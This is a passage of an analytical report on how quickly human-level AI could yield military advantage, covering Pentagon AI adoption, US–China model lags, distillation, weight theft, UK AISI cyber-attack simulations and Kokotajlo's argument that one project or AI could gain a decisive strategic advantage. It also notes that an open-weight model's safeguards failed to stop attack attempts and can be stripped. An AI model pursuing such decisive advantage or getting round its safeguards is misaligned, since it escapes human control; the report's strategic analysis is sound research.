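The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about the civilian economy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting people to use them, and argue that each has its own speed limit. Organisations change slowly and are especially cautious where a mistake could kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that counting users exaggerates adoption. In a survey they cite, 40 per cent of American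 adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for no more than 3.5 per cent of working hours. Their essay explicitly excludes military AI, so applying its conclusion to weapons is an extrapolation.

GAO's figures fit this view well, but the wartime cases do not. A government that fears losing a war can reorganise its industry in two or three years, and the same fear makes soldiers accept equipment that no civilian regulator would approve. Ding and Dafoe's own example supports this, since the Navy needed a world war, several acts of Congress and orders from President Wilson to complete its switch to radio. A state that expected human-level AI to decide the balance of power might act with similar urgency in peacetime.

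A shortage of skilled people held back military electrification. Fiske called for a corps of military electricians in 1890, but the United States did not form one until 1898, during its war with Spain. The comparison with human-level AI is weaker here because AI could help relieve such a shortage itself by writing the manuals, instructing each mechanic, redesigning factories and working out new tactics in simulation. But it could not make officers give up authority. Their resistance delayed radio, and it might be stronger against a system that makes decisions as well as carrying messages.

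### The case for an industrial explosion

Forethought, the research organisation that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, has also studied how quickly AI could expand physical production. In its podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss an "industrial explosion" in which factories and robots build more factories and robots. Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out the argument with numbers in their 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion*.

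Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through a camera and telling an inexperienced mechanic what to do next. They argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers and build the machines for further factories. Davidson and Hadshar think such a system could double in size about once a year with current physical technology. Finally, machines that assemble products atom by atom might copy themselves in days or weeks.

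American aircraft production doubled every year for four years with human workers, so a yearly doubling has a precedent. But the aircraft industry grew by taking resources from other industries. A tenfold rise in the output of the whole economy would require far more mines, power stations and transport, whereas American energy use rose by less than half in five years of war. Weapons production could grow quickly without this expansion, since a state that wants ten million drones can take the materials from civilian industry.

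The wartime cases support the first stage better than the others. American war plants hired millions of people who had never worked in a factory, and engineers divided the work into tasks that newcomers could learn in days or weeks. AI instructors could extend this to harder jobs. They would help less where equipment is the constraint, as it was with artillery shells, because another factory still has to make the forging presses, however soon an AI orders them.

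Factories without human workers would need many more robots than now exist. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2024, while several hundred million people work in manufacturing. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would take more than six years to reach 400 million. One robot may do the work of several people, which would shorten the time needed, but most robots today can only repeat a narrow task and cannot replace a mechanic. The stage in which machines copy themselves within days is much more speculative. It is physically possible, since living cells do it, but no industrial process comes close.

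The evidence suggests that in its first few years, human-level AI could make industry grow as fast as it did in the Second World War, or somewhat faster. That would cut the time to field the most complex weapons from decades to years, but not to weeks. If output doubled every year, it could transform the military balance in five to ten years, though most of the weapons would arrive towards the end of that period.

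### How fast do armed forces adopt AI now?

Software can be fielded without waiting for factories. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy in January. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to make the latest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The strategy lists seven priority projects, each with six months to give a first demonstration. One of them, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

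The most visible result has been GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models and opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that the number of AI users had since grown from 80,000 to 1.5 million, out of 3.5 million people (DefenseScoop, 2026). The platform had almost 1.7 million users by 2 July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports just over 1.7 million two months later, so growth had slowed sharply once about half the workforce had tried the platform.

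Michael said that these people use AI every day, but the Department of War counts everyone who has ever used the platform. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this problem with user numbers. Much of the use is office work. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* mentions job descriptions and reports to Congress, and Michael said AI could cut the drafting of one such report from 200 hours to five, according to Fortune (2026). Faster paperwork should speed up procurement a little, but it does not replace engine tests or crew training.

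New models have arrived more slowly than Hegseth's 30-day target suggests. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the deployment on 9 February. In June the company expected to launch in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). The service opened on 31 August after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). This is not a strict test of the target, because OpenAI had to adapt the product and the Pentagon had to approve it for sensitive information.

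Even so, a delay of almost seven months is long compared with a lead in AI. Software spreads quickly once an organisation approves it, but approval can take longer than the lead lasts. Suppose the leader is six months ahead but needs seven months to get its model to its armed forces, while the rival needs only one. Both forces would then get equivalent AI at the same time.

Disputes with suppliers can cause further delay. The Pentagon reached agreements with eight AI companies in May to use their models on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Next Web counts seven companies and reports that the terms replace safety restrictions Anthropic had insisted on before the Pentagon dropped it as a supplier. More than 580 Google employees had asked their chief executive to refuse classified work. Because of such disputes,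 a country's armed forces may have to use the second-best AI even if the company with the best is based there.

Combat units are adopting AI as well. American forces used frontier models against Iran within a few years of the first ones appearing, much faster than the Navy adopted radio. But using a model to help choose targets requires less reorganisation than building a force around autonomous weapons.

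### Industrial capacity and the AI lead

Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology most benefits the armed forces of countries with a strong civilian industry in it. They compare Russia with Britain before the First World War. The Russian armed forces paid for electrical research, trained specialists and, in 1904, pioneered the jamming of enemy radio. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported essential components. At Tannenberg in 1914, German forces could read detailed Russian orders sent by radio, and the Russian army lost the battle, with 100,000 of its soldiers taken prisoner. In submarines, which needed a smaller group of specialists, Russia stayed much closer to Britain. Ding and Dafoe accept that a single case proves little, although the submarine comparison makes it less likely that Russia's general backwardness explains the result.

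The Pacific war is a starker example. In December 1941 Japan had more aircraft carriers and better torpedoes than the United States. By the end of the war American shipyards had delivered about a hundred more carriers, most of them small, while Japan had added about fifteen. Japan's early lead in equipment and training could not make up for the difference in production.

China now has a larger industrial base than the United States. According to a US Navy estimate that became public in 2023, Chinese shipyards can build about 23 million tons a year, more than 200 times as much as American yards. The International Federation of Robotics reports that China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed 34,000. DJI has at least 70 per cent of the world market for small drones, by common estimates, while American manufacturers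 together make perhaps 100,000 a year.

A simple calculation shows how an industrial lead compares with an AI lead. Suppose that one country has r times the industrial capacity of another, and that human-level AI lets capacity double every T years in both. For the smaller country to draw level before the larger one gets its AI, it needs an AI lead of

T × log₂(r)

China installs almost nine times as many robots as the United States, which is about three doublings. To catch up, the United States would need an AI lead of about three years if AI-run industry doubles every year, or three months if it doubles every month. A small lead in AI can therefore overcome a large industrial disadvantage only if growth is far faster than anything in the wartime record. Forethought discusses whether an authoritarian state might lose the race to human-level AI and still win the race for industrial dominance.

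The real gap in production capacity between China and the United States is harder to measure. Most Chinese yards build merchant ships, and converting them to build warships would take time and require scarce weapons and sensors. Robot installations measure one year's investment, not the total stock of industrial equipment. The United States remains strong in aircraft engines, nuclear submarines and satellites. It can also buy robots and ships from Japan, South Korea and Europe, so much depends on whether its allies would make their factories available. China would still have more capacity for mass production, but these factors could reduce the lead the United States would need from three years to perhaps one or two.

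Industrial capacity matters much less for weapons that are mainly software or that a state needs only in small numbers. A few dozen bombers that no radar could detect might be worth more than thousands of ordinary ones. Capacity matters most in a long war, when both sides have to replace their losses.

The table summarises the evidence for three kinds of capability. The last column assumes human-level AI, existing factories and a government willing to take wartime risks. Its figures are rough judgements based on the cases above and exclude design time. For complex platforms, the lower figure is close to the B-29's 21 months, and the higher figure allows for the greater complexity of modern aircraft and ships.

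| Capability | Fielding time in recent or wartime cases | Main causes of delay | Possible fielding time with human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, such as a cyber tool or a new drone autopilot | Days or weeks for an update in Ukraine; almost seven months for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Security approval, integration with older systems, changes in working habits | Days to a few months |
| Cheap mass-produced hardware, such as small drones | Weeks for a modification; about two years for Ukraine to go from thousands to millions a year | Components, trained operators, new units and tactics | Three months to a year |
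| Complex platforms, such as stealth bombers or submarines | 21 months for the B-29; eight and a half years for the first F-35 squadron | Realistic testing, special tools, skilled suppliers, crew training | Two to five years |

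## How quickly do rivals catch up with the leading AI?

Turning AI into weapons takes little time when the weapons are mostly software, so how long only the leader has them depends mainly on its AI lead. Researchers estimate that lead by comparing released models. Using its Epoch Capabilities Index, the research organisation Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model because its developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, while a closed model stays under its developer's control. The gap between the two gives a rough idea of how soon even a state with no AI companies of its own could have a capability.

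Epoch's four-month figure is the average of the gaps it calculated for every day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The gap was the time since that date. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

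Epoch's test is generous to open-weight models. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so on the scores alone Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. Epoch's test could still count the two as equal, because both scores are uncertain by several points. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag would have been six months instead of four.

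The difference in scores also suggests a longer gap. Open-weight models were eight points behind on average, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining eight points takes about seven months, so four months is probably near the low end of the plausible range.

### The gap between the United States and China

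The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed, so the gap between China and the US needs its own estimate. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were on average seven months behind American ones between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. More recent estimates are similar. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December, gives six to seven. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports a lower range of three to six months.

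Claims that China has almost caught up often rely on percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that Chinese models performed 6 per cent worse than American ones in June, compared with 9 per cent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-run China Daily put the gap at about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Such percentages are a poor measure of the time lag. On Epoch's index, open models trailed closed ones by eight points, which was only about 5 per cent of the top score but represented about seven months' progress.

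Price also makes Chinese models look closer to the frontier. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matched Anthropic's most advanced model in July at a fraction of the cost. In one test, building a website for a fictional coffee shop cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. The price difference matters a great deal to businesses, but most of the models tested could build the site, so the test is weak evidence of which ones could do difficult weapons research.

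By late November the gap seemed to be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the best American model scored 65 on another composite index, from Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model scored 47. The outlet expects new restrictions to widen the gap to as much as nine months. This is its own estimate, and it cites an Epoch finding about cyber capability as if it covered AI in general.

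The leading American companies are much closer to one another. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that score 155.9 and 155.3 on Epoch's index. Google overtook them two weeks later with 156.6, and OpenAI regained the lead two weeks after that with 157.7. In April, Meta released a model that scores 155.1, about two months behind. All these differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. A lead that lasts only a few weeks gives no company much of a head start, although the US government can benefit from whichever company is ahead if that company will work with it.

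### What comparisons of public models miss

American developers often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. Epoch can score only models with enough published results, so its index may leave out the strongest ones.

Public benchmarks can also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, based on data it describes as imperfect. It also describes an error that can make the gap look too large. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often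 run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up can make a model look worse than it is.

A secret Chinese government model would not appear in any of these comparisons. It could be somewhat better than China's commercial models, but a model far ahead of them would probably need more advanced chips than China can spare.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, also discusses the difference between backward-looking and forward-looking measures of the gap. Most published figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The AI lead in this report's formula, g, is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady rate. Suppose the follower is eight points behind and improves by 14 points a year, while the leader has sped up from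 14 points a year to 28. The leader passed the follower's present level only about three and a half months ago, but the follower still needs almost seven months to reach the leader's. The leader's faster progress has halved the backward-looking figure, even though the follower is no closer to catching up.

### How followers catch up

Just knowing that a method works can save a follower a lot of time, as the Soviet Union found after Hiroshima. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures. Google DeepMind had made little information public, but a small academic team came close to reproducing the system within seven months. Similarly, several companies built "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, soon after OpenAI released the first one in 2024.

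Researchers also carry ideas when they change jobs, but this has helped China less than one might expect. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments. But a few who returned are influential, including the head of Moonshot. Ideas also spread through conversations and blog posts.

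The most disputed method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its successes. A follower can skip some of this trial and error by copying the results. According to Hindustan Times, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

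Anthropic says that Chinese companies distill its models on a large scale. Anthropic's first report, described in Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, attributed over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three companies. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 180 million messages over five months to five companies. Several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because American businesses are switching to cheaper Chinese models. One start-up told Bloomberg Businessweek that switching had cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000.

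The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation saves Chinese laboratories about six and a half months. As ChinaTalk summarises the calculation, leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should put them 13 months ahead, judging by past progress. Subtracting the time saved leaves a gap close to the measured one. The institute had little evidence for its estimate, mainly experiments such as DeepSeek's. ChinaTalk thinks followers gain slightly more in total, because they can also buy training data and practice tasks a few months later for much less money.

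Some specialists think people exaggerate the importance of distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that copied answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning that the follower has to do itself. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the benefits are uneven and are largest in skills for which a laboratory has no training process of its own. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that several American companies have in turn built products on Chinese open-weight models.

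For weapons research, it matters where a follower's abilities come from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can do with its own chips, staff and data from what it gets from the United States. They ask what would happen if American companies slowed down, but the distinction also applies if a government keeps its best AI secret, because rivals could not buy access to the model and copy its answers. By ChinaTalk's estimate, China would then be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap.

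### Stolen weights

A rival could still erase the lead in one step by stealing the leading model's weights. The thief would need enough chips to run the model but could skip the training, whereas someone who stole the plans for a stealth aircraft would still have to build it. The weights could also fit on a portable drive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each.

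Model weights have leaked before. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model only with approved researchers, but someone posted them on a public forum within about a week. A government laboratory would presumably guard its model more carefully, but its researchers and engineers would still need regular access to the weights, and the computers running the model would have to be connected to other systems for the AI to be useful.

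A rival that steals a model's weights gets that model, but the weights alone don't give it the knowledge to build the next one. If the leader improves its AI quickly, the stolen copy will soon be out of date. But the rival could use the copy to speed up its own research, so a single theft might still help after the model is no longer at the frontier. ChinaTalk includes theft among the ways China could catch up but gives no figure for its effect.

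### What keeps followers behind

China's main constraint is a shortage of advanced chips. Qian points out that the country's abundant electricity cannot make up for its lack of chips and memory. Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, can perform two quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, according to Tom's Hardware, while Nvidia's Rubin can perform 50 quadrillion. Chinese companies have got around American export controls by renting chips in other Asian countries. The US Commerce Department recently tightened the rules on these rentals, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases as a result.

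More chips bring diminishing returns in the race for the best model. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives the United States a 13-month lead, then doubling that advantage to 32-fold would add only about three months, because 16-fold is already four doublings.

Chips matter more once both sides have human-level AI. A state with 16 times the computing power could run about 16 times as many copies of the same model. Its rival might have equally capable AI but far less of it, and would therefore design weapons more slowly. The difference would appear in the two sides' conversion lags, Dl and Dr, but not in a comparison of their models.

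Secrecy can hold followers back too. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who collect answers for training. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. Anthropic says early evidence shows that the data such customers collect fell by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects them to find ways around the defences. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Customers also have to see the code a model writes and the actions it takes on their computers, so rivals can still learn from those.

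AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap further, because the leader gets the best research tools first. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, worries that Chinese developers could instead narrow it by copying American models just as those models become useful for building better ones. The Chinese company MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

### AI that can attack computer networks

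Cyber capability is the clearest current example of a military technology that takes almost no time to field. A government with a suitable model and enough chips to run it can start using it the same day. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures this capability partly by letting models attack simulated networks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one simulation, The Last Ones, which represents a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

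In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of these simulations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second within weeks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. UK AISI considers the two models' gains in cyber capability some of the largest since it began testing in 2023.

Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 more widely, with safeguards against harmful cyber requests and fewer restrictions for security specialists it had vetted. These decisions limited who could use the two models, but they could not stop another developer from building an equivalent, as OpenAI had just done with GPT-5.5.

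Chinese open-weight models were further behind. UK AISI compared them with closed models on its simulated networks and on 70 short tasks, giving each model five attempts at each task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later comparison based on a separate index of cyber capability, and 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* summarises another study.

| Open-weight model | Source and type of test | Months behind closed models |
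|---|---|---|
| Leading models of January to September 2025 | UK AISI, internal tests | 6 to 10 |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | 4o4-ai, offensive tasks | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | UK AISI, short tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | UK AISI, short tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | UK AISI, simulated networks | just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, cyber index | 6 to 7 |

The gap was smaller in mid-2026 than in 2025, but the later Epoch figure gives little reason to think it is still shrinking. UK AISI also warns that its results do not predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump of April 2026, since GLM-5.2 only equalled closed models from before that jump. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations at its release, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

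A month later, UK AISI and CAISI partly answered this question by testing Kimi K3 together for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to a summary posted on the social network Damus, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first finished a simulation. On average it reached step 17, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

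Kimi K3 did much worse on a test of exploiting 41 known weaknesses in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. American models ran code of their own choosing in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. How quickly China caught up therefore depends on the standard. An occasional success came after about three months, but Kimi K3 was still far from matching the American models' reliability.

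Moonshot then published Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks during the tests. Anyone with the weights can also remove such safeguards, and Moonshot cannot withdraw copies already downloaded. A state with no advanced AI industry could therefore have this capability at the same time as China.

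### How long does a cyber advantage last?

In 2026, the American company with the newest cyber capability kept its lead over other American companies for a matter of weeks. Its lead over China was probably at least four to seven months, and longer if the standard is an attack that works reliably.

Copying can shorten the lag further, because an attacker has to send its program to the victim. A victim that detects the program can study it and sometimes reuse it. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a hacking tool developed by the US National Security Agency. The following month, attackers used it in the WannaCry outbreak, which infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. EternalBlue was leaked, not captured by a victim, but the case shows how quickly others can reuse a cyberweapon once they have it. But the copier gets only that weapon, and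 would still need its own AI to find new weaknesses.

Defenders can also give away information, because a published software fix shows where the weakness was. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. An open-weight model several months behind the frontier could therefore exploit weaknesses that other people, or better models, had found.

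The leader may still gain an advantage that lasts after rivals catch up. UK AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. If they repair most of the important weaknesses before a rival has a similar model, the rival's model will be less useful against them. An attacker could use the same months to break into foreign networks and leave hidden ways back in, some of which would still work after the rival caught up.

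Neither is easy to do in a few months. Many organisations take much longer to update their software, and some old industrial and military systems cannot be updated without replacing equipment. Attackers face problems that the simulations leave out, since UK AISI's networks have no active defenders and do not penalise the model for setting off alarms. A military attack on a particular command network would also require intelligence about that network, and probably a way to get inside it. Fielding time in cyber warfare is therefore short but not always zero.

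The pattern may not carry over to hardware, and not only because hardware has to be manufactured and tested. ChinaTalk thinks China has gained most from following American companies in coding, and is closest to them there. A follower can run copied code to check that it works, then use the result to train its own model. To check an American model's advice on turbine blades the same way, it would have to make the blades. UK AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, and for some kinds of weapons research China's AI may be further behind than the cyber tests suggest. Even so, a seven-month American lead in AI would not bring a new drone into service first if China's larger drone industry could build and field it eight months faster.

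## Can a lead of months be decisive if progress speeds up?

If technology advanced 100 times as fast as it does now, seven months would bring about 58 years of progress at today's pace. Several writers have concluded from calculations like this that a short lead in AI could decide the balance of power. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made this argument in detail in 2019 and later withdrew its central step.

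### Thirty years of progress in three

Kokotajlo was answering Paul Christiano's objection that a billion-dollar project would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world. In the comments under Grace's post, Christiano added that even this would give the project only a modest share of world output. A 10,000-fold rise from $1 billion is $10 trillion, about an eighth of the roughly $80 trillion the world produced in 2014. A 1,000-fold rise would give the project $1 trillion, less than the world's military spending that year.

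One reader objected that a project needs to outmatch only the armies, or could steal the resources it needs. Christiano replied that AI looks better suited to production than to war, which also takes large investments in people and equipment. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal the world's resources and get away with it.

Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. He argued that in the industrial era, a 30-year lead would have been enough for one country to defeat everyone else. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and aircraft of any year would have been helpless against those built 30 years later. He also used the Elo ratings from chess, where a player rated 400 points above another wins about nine times in ten. He guessed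 that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910.

If a 30-year lead was enough at the industrial era's pace, three years should be enough when progress is ten times as fast, and 0.3 years when it is 100 times as fast. Leads of that length are common between technology projects. Kokotajlo also answered the 10,000-fold objection. He argued that a project that keeps its discoveries secret can still use everything that others publish, so it can stay ahead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined. He put the chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

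The argument works only if the leader keeps its secrets for several years. Britain tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thought that one AI project would leak less than a whole economy, and that leaks would not speed up as much as research because people would still do the spying. He also expected investors to support a project that sold little, as Google's parent company had done with DeepMind.

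His own scenario is weaker than he made it sound. The leader's advantage narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. But at 10 to 100 times the industrial-era pace, six months would bring only 5 to 50 years of progress, and the pace would have to be 60 times as fast to bring 30 years of progress in that time.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo wrote that he had confused two measures of a lead when discussing "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA). One is the number of ideas the leader has that its rival lacks. The other is the time the rival needs to acquire as many ideas as the leader has now.

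Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains ten ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If everyone then innovates ten times as fast, the rival gains 100 ideas a year and needs only 0.3 years to gain those 30 ideas. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 ideas that the rival lacks. Its lead in time therefore shrinks as progress speeds up, even if nobody steals ideas.

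How much a lead in time shrinks depends on where new ideas come from. Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If only 10 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from its own work and the rest are public, it is as if a strong wind supplied most of both cars' acceleration. The distance then grows slightly, while the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

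A calculation that extends his model quantifies this. Assume that projects discover ideas in proportion to the ideas they already have, and that the leader and its rival each make a share s of their progress in-house. Only in-house work adds to the hoard, so when progress becomes X times as fast, the hoard grows by a factor of X^s and the lead in time changes by a factor of X^(s−1). The table starts from a hoard of 30 ideas and a lead of three years.

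| Share of progress made in-house | Hoard when progress is 10 times as fast | Lead in time | Hoard when progress is 100 times as fast | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 ideas | 4.5 months | 48 ideas | 17 days |
| 30% | 60 ideas | 7 months | 119 ideas | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 95 ideas | 11 months | 300 ideas | 3.6 months |
| 90% | 238 ideas | 2.4 years | 1,900 ideas | 1.9 years |
| 100% | 300 ideas | 3 years | 3,000 ideas | 3 years |

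A 30-year lead at the original pace was worth 300 ideas. By that standard, a leader that starts three years ahead gains a decisive advantage from a tenfold acceleration only if both sides work entirely in secret. With a hundredfold acceleration, only half of the progress needs to be secret.

A reader of the review asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that a model based on ideas would probably be better than his own. In this example, both measures give the same result. When progress is ten times as fast, his original rule requires a lead of three years, which again means 300 ideas, so a leader with 38 falls well short by either measure.

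Ideas are the more natural measure for comparing weapons, since a tank with 38 improvements is equally good however quickly engineers thought of them. But the leader also needs time to build and use its weapons. If half of the progress is secret and the pace rises a hundredfold, the leader has its 300 ideas but only 3.6 months before the rival has as many.

The model wrongly treats all ideas as equally important. Another reader distinguished a broad advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one in a single important capability. A hoard of 30 ideas might be decisive if one of them could disable an enemy's communications, while 300 ideas about better engines might not be.

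The table also assumes that the rival does as much research of its own as the leader. Suppose the leader gains 100 ideas a year, of which 70 are public, while the rival gains the same 70 and only ten of its own. The leader's hoard then grows by 20 ideas a year, from 30 to 90 after three years, and its lead in time grows from four and a half months to thirteen and a half. This gives some support to a claim that Kokotajlo kept after the retraction, that a single corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He gave no calculation, and the claim would depend on the corporation's rivals being much smaller.

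### If most research becomes secret

AI companies may come to make much more of their progress in-house. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that companies use their new systems internally first and could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. They estimate that once AI can do expert-level AI research at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of people. With that much AI labour, a company would depend much less on public research, which would move it towards the bottom of the table.

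Chan and colleagues' estimate of how fast progress could become depends on the returns to research effort, r. If r is above 1, the AI workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress accelerates. Historical data give central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and that shortages of computing power for experiments, or training runs that take months, could slow progress.

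Suppose this happens, the pace rises steadily, and a rival follows the same path six months behind. After a year and a half, the leader is ahead by its last six months of work, or about three and a half years of progress at the original pace. That could be a large difference in AI. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems of 2023 could complete only those AI research tasks that take people seconds, while those of 2026 can complete tasks that take experts hours to days. But this lead is far less than 30 years, and it is in AI rather than in weapons.

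In 2025, discussing the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on LessWrong with its author, Tom Davidson of Forethought, Kokotajlo argued that when progress is 100 times as fast, a six-month lead should correspond to a 50-year lead in military technology. This is compatible with his retraction if the leader's own AI systems do nearly all the research. He also argued that the leader would have fewer leaks, because AI systems would have replaced the employees who might defect or sell secrets.

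Davidson agreed that there would be less spying but thought companies give away more by selling and publishing, as OpenAI had with its first reasoning model. He also expected copying to speed up along with design, since an AI that can invent a product should be able to reverse-engineer one at least as quickly. Kokotajlo replied that human engineers would still need months or years to do so, by which time the product would be obsolete.

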